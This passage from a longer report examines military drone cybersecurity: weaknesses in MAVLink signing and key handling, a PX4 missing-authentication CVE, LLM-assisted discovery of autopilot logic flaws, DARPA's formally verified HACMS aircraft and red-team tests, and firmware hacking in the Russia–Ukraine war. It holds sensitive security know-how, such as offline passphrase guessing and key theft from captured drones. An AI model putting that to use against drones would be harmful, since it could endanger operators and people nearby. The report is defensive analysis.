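Security problems in business IT systems can also affect weapons, because the two sometimes share networks. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covered 24 of the Pentagon's business IT programmes. Two had no strategy for reducing cyber threats, and four had no plan to introduce zero trust by the 2027 deadline.

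The Project On Government Oversight says DOT&E has removed the public links to 25 years of its annual reports, which may make these issues harder for outsiders to follow in future. The group keeps copies in its own archive.

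## MAVLink and the open-source autopilots in cheap military drones

Many cheap military drones run one of two autopilots, ArduPilot or PX4. Anyone can download their code, whereas outsiders cannot read the software of the weapons that GAO's auditors described. Both autopilots receive commands in a public message format called MAVLink.

A MAVLink message has a header that identifies the sender and the type of message, a payload that holds the content, and a checksum that detects transmission errors. The ground station sends orders such as a new waypoint, and the drone sends back its position, battery level and other data. The messages are short enough for a slow, cheap radio to carry.

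### From hobby aircraft to attack drones

Lorenz Meier created MAVLink and PX4 and now runs Auterion, a company that sells drone software to governments and businesses. The Dronecode Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, looks after both projects. ArduPilot, a separate project, also uses MAVLink messages, so one ground station program can fly drones from many manufacturers. A manufacturer can also change its supplier of radios or circuit boards without rewriting all its software. This suits wartime workshops that have little money and must use whatever parts they can get.

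The best-known military use of ArduPilot is probably Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, in which small drones took off from trucks near their targets. Chris Anderson, one of the project's founders, commented online that footage of the attack showed ArduPilot. He was well placed to recognise it, but a technical description from the drones' builders would be stronger evidence. The pilots reportedly controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks. Phone networks delay the pilot's corrections, so an autopilot that keeps the aircraft steady by itself would help.

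Western suppliers also build military drones around MAVLink. In July 2026, engineers from 14 companies met at Auterion's factory in Virginia to try out MAVLink-Military, a draft extension of the format for armed forces. They completed seven working integrations in two days, according to the Dronecode Foundation's *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026). The participants included Neros Technologies, which makes FPV drones under contracts with the US Army and Marine Corps, and Production Systems Automation, which builds autopilots based on PX4 for defence customers. This is good evidence that military suppliers work with MAVLink, but it doesn't show which weapons in service depend on it.

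MAVLink-Military is most complete in its commands for payloads, the equipment a drone carries. A Reaper has a separate system for managing its weapons, but on a small drone the same message format could carry both flight and payload commands, so an intruder who could forge one kind might be able to forge the other.

Many FPV drones run simpler software written for racing and receive the pilot's stick movements over a radio-control link separate from MAVLink. PX4 can accept manual control by either route, and operators can choose which has priority, according to the release notes for PX4 version 1.17. Protecting MAVLink messages may therefore leave the radio-control link open to attack.

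### How MAVLink signs a message

Version 1 of MAVLink has only the checksum, which an attacker can recalculate for a forged message. Version 2 has the same weakness unless the owner turns on signing, which adds 13 bytes to each message. MAVLink's official specification, *Message Signing (Authentication)*, divides these bytes as follows.

| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Link number | 1 byte | Identifies the radio or cable that carries the message |
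| Timestamp | 6 bytes | Counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015 |
| Signature | 6 bytes | Lets a receiver with the secret key check the message |

The ground station and the drone share a secret key of 32 bytes. To sign a message, the sender joins the key and the message end to end and runs them through SHA-256, a public function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. The first 48 bits of that number are the signature:

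signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link number + timestamp)

The plus signs mean that the parts are joined end to end, not added. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if its result differs.

Some secondary descriptions get this construction wrong. ArduPilot's *Packet Signing* names a different function, SHA-512. A Korean guide, Quad Lab's *MAVLINK 2 메시지 서명*, names HMAC, a method that applies the function twice. The difference from HMAC matters because someone who sees the full 256-bit result of a single pass of SHA-256 can calculate the result for a longer message without knowing the key. MAVLink transmits only 48 of the 256 bits, too few for this attack.

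The timestamp protects against replay. The drone rejects a signed message that is older than the last one it accepted from the same sender on the same link. It also rejects a message more than a minute behind its own clock. The drone keeps a separate record for each link because a message sent over a slow radio may arrive after a later one sent over Wi-Fi. With a single record, the drone would reject the slower message as old.

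These checks depend on the drone having roughly the right time after a restart. Under the specification, the drone should save the time regularly, ideally at least once a minute. An earlier edition of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* acknowledged that people usually switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. The saved time then typically goes back to when the owner installed the key. A satellite fix can correct the clock, but the drone may not get one immediately.

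Guessing a signature is impractical. A 48-bit signature has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible values, so an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second would need about 4,500 years on average to forge one message. Many cheap radios could not carry that many guesses. The shortest signed messages take about 26 bytes, so a link with a capacity of 64,000 bits a second can carry only about 300 of them each second.

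Signing doesn't encrypt a message, so an eavesdropper can still read the drone's position and its orders. Signing also uses some radio capacity. For example, the message a drone regularly sends to report that it is still running grows from 21 bytes to 34.

### Keys on a memory card

An attacker would do better to target the key. MAVLink lets an owner create one from a typed passphrase, and its developer guide suggests that every ground station should offer this. A short passphrase makes a weak key, because someone who has recorded a signed message can test guesses against it on a computer, without being slowed by the drone or its radio. Eight random lower-case letters give about 209 billion combinations, which a machine making a billion guesses a second could try in three and a half minutes. Such a search could not feasibly find a random 32-byte key.

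The word "signature" is also slightly misleading, because the same key both creates and checks a signature, so every device that can check an order can also forge one. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* tells owners to install the key on every ground station and onboard companion computer that communicates with the autopilot. Malware on any of those computers could sign an order as convincingly as the pilot's station.

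A PX4 drone stores the key in a file on a removable memory card. Certified military equipment is supposed to erase its keys when someone opens the case, but an enemy soldier who finds a crashed PX4 drone may be able to read the card. If the unit gave all its drones the same key, it must then replace the key by hand on the others, because PX4 cannot change keys automatically.

Installing the first key is risky because a drone without one cannot distinguish its owner's commands from a stranger's. PX4 once accepted keys only over a USB cable. According to a newer edition of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, it now accepts them over any link, though never while the drone is armed (its motors ready to run). The developers warn owners to install the key before using the drone on an untrusted link. A stranger who installed one first would lock out the legitimate ground station until someone removed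 the key file from the card.

Even with a signing key in place, the autopilots accept some unsigned messages. PX4 exempts a few status messages and, on some links, warnings about nearby aircraft. On ArduPilot, a connection set to MAVLink version 1 stays unprotected, according to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*. PX4's developers also acknowledge that nobody has audited their implementation of signing, although the protocol itself was audited when it was drafted.

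### CVE-2026-1579

On 31 March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an advisory about a weakness in PX4. It lists the defence industry, transport and emergency services as sectors concerned. Dolev Aviv of the aviation security company Cyviation had reported the weakness to CISA, and it is numbered CVE-2026-1579 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

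The CVE entry *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026) states that MAVLink does not require authentication by default. When message signing is off, anyone with access to the MAVLink interface can send any message, including one that opens a command line on the autopilot's computer. An intruder could then give the drone orders, which is the fourth level of compromise. PX4's guide says the intruder could also upload a new mission, change files or end the flight.

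The entry gives the weakness a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 under one version of the standard scoring system and 9.3 under a newer one. The scores reflect how much harm an attacker could do after reaching the interface, and how little skill or permission that would take. They don't estimate how likely an attacker is to reach it. A drone that carries its MAVLink messages inside a well-protected radio link is much less exposed than one that accepts them from an open network, but the weakness has the same scores in both.

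CISA knew of no public exploitation of CVE-2026-1579 when it published the advisory, and there is no documented case of an attacker using it to take over a military drone. But an army that had taken over enemy drones this way would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of reports is only limited evidence that it hasn't happened in a war.

The entry lists only one affected product, the simulator build of PX4 version 1.16.0. OSV's copy of the record, *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), was updated in July and still lists only that version. But the weakness comes from PX4's default settings, and the developers' guide describes the same open default without limiting it to version 1.16.0. An owner who checked only the version number could wrongly conclude that a drone running another version was safe.

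### A flaw or a setting

CYVIATION calls the missing authentication a critical security flaw that could let an intruder take full control of a drone. PX4's developers say the default is intentionally open to make development and testing easier, and they hold the drone's manufacturer responsible for securing its links. *Major PX4 drone software vulnerability raises hijacking concerns*, an article in the trade publication DroneDJ, describes the problem as severe but fixable with better configuration.

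The developers have a reasonable case, because they supply one component and cannot know which radio a manufacturer will pair with it. If that radio encrypts and authenticates everything it carries, signing each MAVLink message as well adds little protection against outsiders. In *Message Signing In PX4*, an undated forum thread, a user named John asked whether the project planned to add signing, as a proposed change had been open since 2021. A reply quoted in the thread recommended encrypting the connection instead. An early implementation of signing also slowed PX4 down, because it calculated a signature for every outgoing message even with signing switched off.

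However, owners of PX4 version 1.16.0, the version named in CISA's advisory, apparently could not turn on signing just by changing a setting. The Quad Lab guide from April 2025 said that PX4 did not officially support signing, and the release notes for version 1.17 do not list it. According to the notes for version 1.18, signing now follows the MAVLink specification. CISA's advisory recommended signing without mentioning the apparent lack of support. Owners of version 1.16.0 probably had to protect the radio link or install newer software, so the critics have the better argument for that version.

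Calling the open default a configuration choice also assumes that someone chooses it. A small workshop may have no security specialist, and a test flight would not show that a drone is unprotected. The buyer might never learn that signing existed. If autopilots blocked flight by default until the owner installed a key or declined one, the choice would be harder to overlook, though this would cause developers some irritation.

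### When the autopilot mishandles a genuine order

Signing cannot help if the autopilot misinterprets an order from its own pilot. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched PX4 and ArduPilot for logic flaws, which make a program do the wrong thing without necessarily crashing. They automated the search with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

Such flaws are hard to find because one order passes through many parts of the program. In PX4, for example, one module receives an order to move, another turns it into a target position, and others work out what the motors should do. If two modules use different versions of the same information, the drone can misbehave even though each module works correctly by itself.

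The researchers first used conventional analysis software to trace each MAVLink command and collect the relevant code. In a small trial with one flaw, the model GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three attempts when given selected code, but none of the four models tested found it in the complete source files.

In the full system, one AI agent reads the selected code and proposes possible flaws. Another writes a test for each proposal and runs it in a flight simulator. A third checks the simulated flight's log for the predicted misbehaviour. This last step matters because a language model can produce a convincing explanation of a flaw that doesn't exist.

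The first agent proposed 428 flaws. The system set aside 235 because they depended on equipment such as camera mounts or winches, which the simulator could not reproduce adequately. It tested the other 193 and rejected 46. Two experts then checked the remaining 147 by hand, rejected 40 and merged two pairs of duplicates, leaving 105 previously unknown flaws.

More than a quarter of the flaws that the system reported were therefore false alarms, so people still had to check them. The system also missed some real flaws. In a separate trial using 25 logs of flights with a confirmed flaw, the third agent recognised the flaw in 19. The autopilots probably contain more flaws than the 105 that this method could confirm.

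Of the confirmed flaws, 57 involved commands that the autopilot failed to check or process properly. Another 29 arose because parts of the program had conflicting information about the drone's current state, 11 broke the MAVLink specification, and eight affected safeguards such as no-fly zones. In one PX4 case, a drone ordered to pause switched to "hold" mode but kept flying to the next waypoint. The pilot would see "hold" on the screen while the drone approached the obstacle that had prompted the order.

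In another case, PX4 accepted a new no-fly zone but did not reliably recheck the mission it had already loaded, so the drone could fly into the zone. PX4 also let an operator move the drone's home position into a no-fly zone during a flight, so an automatic return home would take the drone into the zone.

Liang and colleagues ran all their tests in simulators. They did not look for flaws in sensor software or the lowest levels of flight control, and they left out GPS spoofing. Many of the flaws they found are mainly safety problems, because they appear when a legitimate operator gives ordinary commands. To exploit them, an outsider would usually need to be able to send commands to the drone already, and someone who can do that has simpler ways to misuse it.

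The faulty safeguards matter more for security because a no-fly zone could be a last barrier against an intruder who has a stolen key or malware in the ground station. The simulated flights are good reason not to rely on that barrier in PX4 without further testing. Testing can find flaws but can't rule them out, so the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to prove mathematically that key parts of a drone's software were correct.

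## DARPA's attempt to build a drone that resists hijacking

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) began in 2012 and covered both aircraft and ground vehicles. The aircraft project had US$18 million and four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. Its members were the aircraft-electronics maker Rockwell Collins, Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the Australian developers of seL4, a small operating-system core. DARPA also hired professional hackers, called the Red Team, to attack the aircraft before anyone modified them and again after each phase.

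### An hour to break into a helicopter

The first aircraft was a hobby quadcopter with software from ArduPilot. The Red Team compromised it in several ways, including through its unencrypted radio link. The second was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter nearly 10 metres long that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Boeing's engineers were confident that it was immune to cyberattack, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

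The Red Team broke into the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory faults in other suppliers' components, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the team could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere, so the attack reached the fourth level of compromise, commanding.

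The helicopter has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and manages the camera. The mission computer's software was one large program running on Linux, with no internal barriers, so an intruder who got into the camera controls could reach everything else.

### What a proof adds to a test

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that code meets a written specification. For example, if a drone's route can have up to 100 waypoints, the specification might forbid the software from storing a waypoint outside that list. Data written in the wrong place can overwrite other parts of the program, and attackers commonly break into computers by causing such errors.

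The programmer adds a check that rejects any waypoint number above 100. Tests with the numbers 1, 50, 100 and 101 all give the correct result. But a proof has to cover every number that could arrive, and this one fails because zero and negative numbers pass the check but lie outside the list. Once the programmer also rejects numbers below 1, the proof succeeds, and that rule needs no further tests.

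Proofs about real software are far too long to check by hand, so a computer program checks each step. People still write the specification, and the proof doesn't cover dangers they left out.

### Separate compartments

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls which programs may use which memory and devices, so a fault in it can expose the whole system. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers proved that it meets its specification. They also proved that, in a correctly configured system, no program can read or change another's data without explicit permission, or gain permissions that the system's rules don't allow.

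The HACMS engineers used seL4 to divide the mission computer into compartments. On the quadcopter, one compartment held the secret keys and checked every order from the ground. Another held the camera software, the Wi-Fi connection and an ordinary copy of Linux, which the engineers assumed an attacker would break into. Only a narrow channel for image data connected the two. An attacker in the camera compartment could not read the keys and could reach the flight computer only through the component that checked orders.

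Boeing's engineers first moved the helicopter's old software onto seL4 as a single block, which by itself made nothing safer. They then split the software into compartments and rewrote the most important ones. They also added authentication, which the NATO control standard STANAG 4586 had not provided. The team used mathematical analysis to check that a ground station could give only permitted kinds of orders.

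The quadcopter received a new autopilot, SMACCMPilot, written in a programming language that rules out many memory errors. The autopilot accepts only authenticated messages that follow the message format exactly. DARPA says the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code.

The proofs did not cover all of this software. The project's final report, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), describes a fault in a driver (a program that operates a piece of hardware) that made the quadcopter fail under heavy load. Finding and fixing it took at least a month of one person's work. In the helicopter's software, two tools that generated code used different sizes for the same storage area. One tool's code wrote 300 bytes into a 67-byte space, and the program crashed. The new language was supposed to prevent this kind of error, but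 it could not check code that a different tool had produced.

### Six weeks with the source code

Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the Red Team had all the source code and documents, attended design meetings, and tested the aircraft after each of three 18-month phases.

DARPA gave the Red Team six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter, but the team failed to get in. DARPA then gave the team access to the camera compartment to simulate a successful break-in there. Even with full control of that camera compartment and permission to run its own programs, the team could not break out of the compartment.

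The final helicopter flights took place in Arizona in February 2017. The first attack came through a USB socket. American military systems usually restrict USB devices, but this helicopter used one to store flight data, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). The Red Team built a maintenance device that carried a virus. On the old software, the virus spread from the data recorder and disabled the camera, but on the new software it stayed in the recorder's compartment.

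Boeing wrote the second attack itself, to imitate a supplier tampering with the camera software. In one flight mode, the helicopter circles whatever point on the ground the camera is looking at. The altered software reported a false point outside the permitted area. Isolation alone could not prevent this, because the camera was supposed to send coordinates. A separate program tracked the helicopter's position and speed relative to the boundary and made the helicopter circle in place before it crossed. The attacker could still misdirect the helicopter inside the boundary.

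DARPA says it was confident enough to risk the lives of two test pilots during an attack in flight. Other accounts mention one safety pilot, who could switch off the automatic system and fly by hand, so the risk was smaller than DARPA's description suggests.

In April 2017 the team demonstrated the quadcopter in Virginia. Attackers entered the camera compartment over Wi-Fi. On an unprotected version that contained a known weakness, they replaced the secret keys, locked out the legitimate ground station and landed the drone in "hostile territory". They also replaced the operators' video with a picture of a skull. On the protected version, they found only blank memory where the keys should have been. They then overloaded the camera compartment until it crashed, but the drone kept flying under its operator's control, and the operator restarted the camera within seconds.

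The Red Team concluded in its final report that the vehicles resisted most forms of attack "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". It found no memory corruption and no escape from isolation in the verified components. This is strong evidence, because the same team had easily beaten the original aircraft and knew far more about the new ones than an enemy normally would, but it applies only to the rebuilt parts. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified, because seL4 did not support its processor. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the ground station. But the flight computer also handled satellite navigation, so a false GPS signal would not have had to pass through seL4.

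On 6 August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention, and invited attendees to attack it. Nobody succeeded, according to Gernot Heiser's *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers* (2021). Heiser helped develop seL4, but Air & Space Forces Magazine also reported that the software withstood the attempt. The result is weaker evidence of the drone's security than the Red Team's tests, because visitors to a convention have little time to study a drone.

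### An order that breaks no rule

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, because a military user might have a good reason to do so. If an attacker takes over that user's identity, they write, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". They also accepted that jamming could still block genuine orders.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examines harmful orders that an intruder in the ground station or a disgruntled employee could send. SMACCMPilot would accept these orders because they are authenticated and well-formed. For example, an order to open the parachute while the drone is climbing could cause a crash. ArduPilot's documentation tells operators not to do this, but the autopilot did not enforce the rule.

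Other orders are dangerous only in combination. A drone may have several settings for how sharply it tilts, each with its own permitted range. Values that are safe on their own can together make the drone unstable, and checking messages one at a time would miss the problem.

A stricter specification could forbid such cases, but someone has to think of them first. Some harmful orders also look normal. An intruder's message sending a drone to a new waypoint over enemy territory may be identical to one its own pilot would send on a real mission.

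### A monitor between the station and the autopilot

Runtime monitoring means checking a program's behaviour while it runs, and the helicopter's boundary check was a simple example. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) propose a more general monitor, DATUM, in *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types*. DATUM checks orders before the autopilot receives them.

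DATUM checks messages against written rules about their order and the values they contain. If a ground station announces a route of 25 waypoints, for example, the monitor can require exactly 25, in sequence. This rule addresses a real fault in which a drone began following waypoints left over from a failed upload. Operators can also add a rule as soon as they learn of a weakness, without waiting for the autopilot's developers to fix it.

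An attacker who had broken into the drone's network software could bypass the monitor by sending orders straight to the autopilot. The paper on stealthy attacks therefore combines DATUM with seL4, which keeps the network software in a separate compartment, so orders have to pass through the monitor.

The researchers tried this with ArduPilot and PX4 in a simulator. DATUM detected all three kinds of attack they sent, but they had written rules for those attacks beforehand, so the result is little evidence that it would detect attacks nobody has anticipated. On PX4, the average message delay rose from about 1 millisecond to 7. Isolation caused nearly all the increase, and the monitor added about a quarter of a millisecond. The complete system needed more than twice as much memory on ArduPilot and about 50% more on PX4. The researchers expected similar results on a real drone but did not fly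 one.

Strict rules can also hinder a legitimate pilot. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a pilot who opens the parachute at a normally forbidden moment to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. Engineers can loosen the rules, but an intruder in the ground station can also use any exception they allow. If the monitor reports a forbidden order to the pilot, malware in the station might hide the warning.

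### Few drones, but other military vehicles

SMACCMPilot has not been widely adopted, according to Amorim and colleagues, although the project published its software and tools for anyone to use. The seL4 kernel has been open source since July 2014, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

Rockwell Collins' report suggests several reasons. The new programming language had few ready-made components, and its restrictions made existing code harder to convert. Rebuilding the helicopter's software after a change could take more than 20 minutes. Engineers also struggled to trace faults through layers of automatically generated code. A military manufacturer would need better documentation and training, and would still have to get the finished system certified.

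Hardware was another obstacle. Boeing had to replace the helicopter's mission computer because the old processor lacked features seL4 required. The quadcopter's small flight computer could not keep programs in separate areas of memory, so the team gave it a simpler operating system and mounted a second computer on top of the drone to run seL4. An extra computer would add cost and weight to a cheap attack drone that may fly only once.

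*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* argues that its method can cost less than traditional testing, because engineers need to verify only the critical parts and can leave old software in an isolated compartment. This argument is more convincing for an expensive aircraft with a long service life than for a disposable drone whose builders change its parts every few months.

DARPA says it has also successfully applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but it does not say how many of these entered service with the software. Congress ordered the Pentagon to study the tools in the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act.

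DARPA's later programme PROVERS, still under way in 2025, aims to make formal verification practical for non-specialist engineers. One of its teams, led by Rockwell Collins' successor, Collins Aerospace, is again working with seL4. PROVERS shows continuing military interest, but because it is a research programme, it is not evidence that existing armed drones run verified software.

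## Drone firmware attacked in the Russia–Ukraine war

In the Russia–Ukraine war, volunteers rewrite the software of commercial drones to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. Both armies fly quadcopters from DJI, which opposes military use of its products and announced in April 2022 that it was suspending sales to both countries. Soldiers get the drones through intermediaries. Early in the war, they urgently needed to modify them because a DJI drone broadcast its pilot's position.

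### A receiver that located the pilot

DJI introduced AeroScope in November 2017, when governments were worried about drones near airports. It is a ground receiver that picks up an identification signal from DJI drones in flight, at ranges of more than 30 miles (about 50 kilometres). It shows the drone's serial number and the pilot's location on a map, according to DroneDJ. Airports, police departments and prisons were typical customers. DJI had AeroScope customers in both Russia and Ukraine, and its spokesman Adam Lisberg said wartime uses "were never anticipated".

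Ukraine's government believed that Russia was using AeroScope to find drone pilots and shell them. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, publicly asked DJI to block its products from helping Russia. DJI replied that the function could not be turned off. That was false, as drone researchers had quietly shown in 2018, according to C4ISRNET (2022). A spokesman for a Ukrainian air reconnaissance unit told the outlet that Russian forces could find its pilots and begin targeting them within five or six minutes.

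It is unclear how many pilots died this way. In March 2022 a Ukrainian DJI dealer posted a video of a grenade exploding beside a drone that had just landed, as a warning about AeroScope. DroneXL (2022), a drone news site, could not verify the video, and its timestamp was from 2016. Even if the video is genuine, it does not show how the attacker found the drone, because someone nearby could have watched it land. An instructor who worked with the Ukrainian military said that casualties were high at first, but blamed pilots for taking too few precautions.

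DJI confirmed in 2022 that the signal was unencrypted, DroneXL reported, so Russia may not have needed AeroScope. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the problem as *CVE-2022-29945*, which covers DJI drones sold from 2017 through 2022. Researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany later demonstrated how to decode the signal, and anyone with suitable software and a cheap radio could then locate a pilot, according to DroneXL (2023). The signal was also easy to forge. C4ISRNET describes free programs that imitate it to fill an AeroScope user's map with drones that don't exist.

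In May 2022 Ukrainian pilots began using a free program, CIAJeepDoors, to stop their DJI drones from broadcasting the pilot's location. It came on a small black box that plugged into the drone. The program left DJI's firmware unchanged and used a command already in it to switch the signal off. DJI then started making drones without that command, and an officer in Ukraine's 68th Jager Brigade said they began to appear around June. Hiding the pilot of one of these newer drones required changing the firmware itself.

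### What the replacement firmware changes

Factory firmware suits hobbyists who have to obey aviation rules, because it limits how high and far the drone can fly and keeps it out of no-fly zones. Replacement firmware typically removes these limits and the identification signal. It may also let the drone use larger batteries, which keep it in the air longer.

Some versions let the pilot fly without GPS, so spoofing does not affect the drone's course. The pilot must then steer by the camera picture and correct for wind, and the drone cannot use satellites to return home if the command link fails.

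The replacement firmware removes no-fly zones, which also helps against spoofing. Factory firmware may prevent a drone from flying near an airport, so a false position at an airport could ground a drone that is somewhere else.

Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser, has described firmware that makes a Mavic drone climb when it encounters electronic interference. The extra height gives the pilot a better chance of regaining control. He said this had helped some drones last for months, according to 112.ua.

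### Russia's "1001" firmware

A volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front produces the best-known Russian replacement for DJI's drone firmware. The group opened a Telegram channel in early July 2023 and released the first version of its "1001" firmware for the DJI Mavic 3 a few weeks later. By July 2025 the firmware had reached version 53 and covered other DJI models. *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* gives the fullest account of how the group works. Its author, Oleg Shakirov, is a Russian cybersecurity expert who was a visiting scholar at the Fletcher School, a US graduate school of international affairs.

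The group distributes "1001" through service centres rather than as a public download. A technician there installs the firmware on the drone from a specially prepared laptop called a terminal. The group supplies the terminals, which appear to receive new versions of the firmware from its remote servers. Shakirov thinks the group chose this method to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians, although there have been occasional reports of leaks.

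By August 2024 the group claimed to have more than 400 service centres, most of them in the war zone. It also claimed to have modified more than 90,000 drones, an average of 7,500 a month since July 2023. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military at the Center for Naval Analyses, doubted the number, and DroneXL (2024) noted that nobody could check it independently. The group's claimed total reached 100,000 on 16 August 2024, about 200,000 on 2 March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May.

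Shakirov considers these totals believable. An increase of 100,000 between August and March is about 500 drones a day, or one or two at each service centre. The network could therefore have done the work, though this doesn't confirm that it did. The total is also a poor guide to how many modified drones Russia has at any one time, because many will have crashed or been shot down. Robotics Press' *400,000 Modified DJI Mavics in Ukraine Redefine the Western Procurement Risk Calculus* later repeated a claim of more than 400,000 that Bendett had found on Russian military blogs. No independent count supports that number either.

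*‘DIY Warfare’* (Omelicheva, 2026) describes Orbita, a Russian communications and targeting system that also came from outside the state defence industry. Volunteers can work quickly because they don't have to wait for an official order. But hundreds of service centres had come to depend on the group's own servers, so an attacker could disrupt them all from one place.

### The attack of July 2025

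In July 2025 the group announced that intruders had broken into its servers. The intruders had displayed a false message on the terminals and then shut the servers down, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The group told service centres to disconnect their terminals until further notice, so the centres could not install the firmware.

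The developers said the intruders had not altered the firmware and called the risk of hidden malicious code "extremely low". They later said they had checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. Nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the check, which would also have missed any alteration made more than a week before the attack.

The intruders' behaviour supports the developers, however. Someone who had planted a hidden function in the firmware would have wanted technicians to keep installing it. The intruders instead put a message on every screen and shut the servers down, which alerted the group and stopped the installations. They seem to have wanted disruption, although an attacker who had finished an earlier, secret operation might also behave this way.

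Altering the code in a drone would have taken much more than stopping the servers. The intruders would have had to write a working, modified version of the firmware, put it on the server and get the terminals to accept it. Technicians would then have had to install it on one drone at a time. Drones already in service would have kept their firmware until someone updated them. The intruders managed to send a message to the terminals, but there is no evidence that they went further. The attack therefore didn't compromise any aircraft, even at the lowest of the five levels.

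The attack could still have reduced the number of drones ready for the front. At the rate the group claimed for spring 2025, about 560 a day, a one-week stoppage would have delayed about 3,900 modifications. Shakirov pointed out that Russian units had other ways to modify drones, so the network's closure would not have paralysed them. The Record later wrote that the attack had disabled the system only briefly.

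Part of the disruption came from the group's own caution, because it could not immediately rule out tampering and had to stop using terminals that may have been working properly. An attacker can interrupt technicians' work by making them doubt an update, even without changing the firmware. If the terminals could have checked a signature made with a key kept off the group's servers, the technicians would have had a reason to trust the copies they already had.

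No one had claimed the attack when Shakirov wrote about it. He thought Ukrainian military intelligence or another Ukrainian agency was a reasonable guess, given how specialised the target was, but he had no direct evidence.

### The failure of February 2024

Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, the military intelligence agency known as HUR or GUR, claimed an earlier attack on Russian drone software. On 8 February 2024, it announced in *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* that a cyberattack had caused the software to fail on a massive scale. Russian forces used the software to modify DJI drones, set up their controllers, fly them from a computer and send video to command posts. The software relied on web servers to tell friendly equipment from foreign.

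According to the agency, the servers had stopped working, so the system treated all its users as foreign and refused them access. If a drone's controller really needed authorization from a server, an attack on the server could keep pilots from flying drones they had already modified. That would be more serious than the July 2025 attack, which interrupted only new installations and updates.

The agency called the data preliminary, wrote that controlling the drones was "probably impossible", and added that Russian operators were trying to switch to manual control. If that worked, the drones could still fly. Shakirov identifies the target as COS Project, a volunteer group that makes firmware for drone controllers and monitors. He reports a smaller effect than the agency did, saying that users could not update their controllers.

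The attackers apparently flooded COS Project's servers with requests until the servers stopped responding. This does not require breaking into a server and does not let the attacker change its files. It is unclear whether the attackers did anything else. The IT Army of Ukraine, a group of volunteer hackers, also claimed responsibility, so unless the claimants worked together, at least one may have exaggerated.

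In a third incident, also in July 2025, hackers claimed to have crippled the Russian drone maker Gaskar and disrupted its building's security system so badly that staff set off the fire alarm to unlock the doors. They predicted that thousands of drones would fail to reach the front. Gaskar acknowledged an attempted attack but said it was working normally. The Record could not verify the hackers' account.

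### Malware for whoever captures the drone

Russian units repair and reuse Ukrainian FPV drones that come down after jamming. They connect the drone to a computer and install new settings or firmware. In 2025, reports spread that some of these drones carried malware meant to harm whoever tried this.

The most detailed account came from the Telegram channel of a Russian project that trains drone pilots. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* lists the three kinds of virus the channel described. One burned out the computer's USB port. Another blocked all attempts to replace the drone's firmware. A third stayed hidden until the Russians flew the drone, then let Ukrainians take control of it or revealed where the pilot and the workshop were.

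Blocking new firmware is the most plausible of these effects, because many small processors have a setting that prevents anyone from reading or replacing their software. Calling this a virus would be an exaggeration. Software alone is unlikely to burn out a USB port, but a circuit that fed too much voltage into the port could, and so could ordinary crash damage. Russian technicians might therefore have mistaken a short circuit for sabotage.

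The third effect would be the most valuable to Ukraine and the hardest to achieve. The malware would have to survive the installation of new firmware, perhaps by residing on a second chip. The drone would then need to send its position over a radio that Ukrainian forces could receive, or accept their commands over a link that the Russians had not replaced. This is possible, but the Russian project published no flight data or captured code as evidence of it.

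A Forbes article by Vikram Mittal brought the story to a wider audience. According to Euromaidan Press, the article's evidence was a social media video and a Reddit post, which described the same three effects. The similarity suggests that the accounts share a source, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Mittal thought the malware could also stop Russian engineers from studying captured drones to develop countermeasures. That purpose is plausible, but it doesn't show that the malware worked or how many drones carried it.

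A captor can limit the damage by plugging the drone into a separate computer that has no network connection and holds nothing valuable. Captured drones warrant much more suspicion than the approved drives at Creech, and the Russian project advised its readers to check each drone with a USB analyser before plugging it in.

### Explosives inside video goggles

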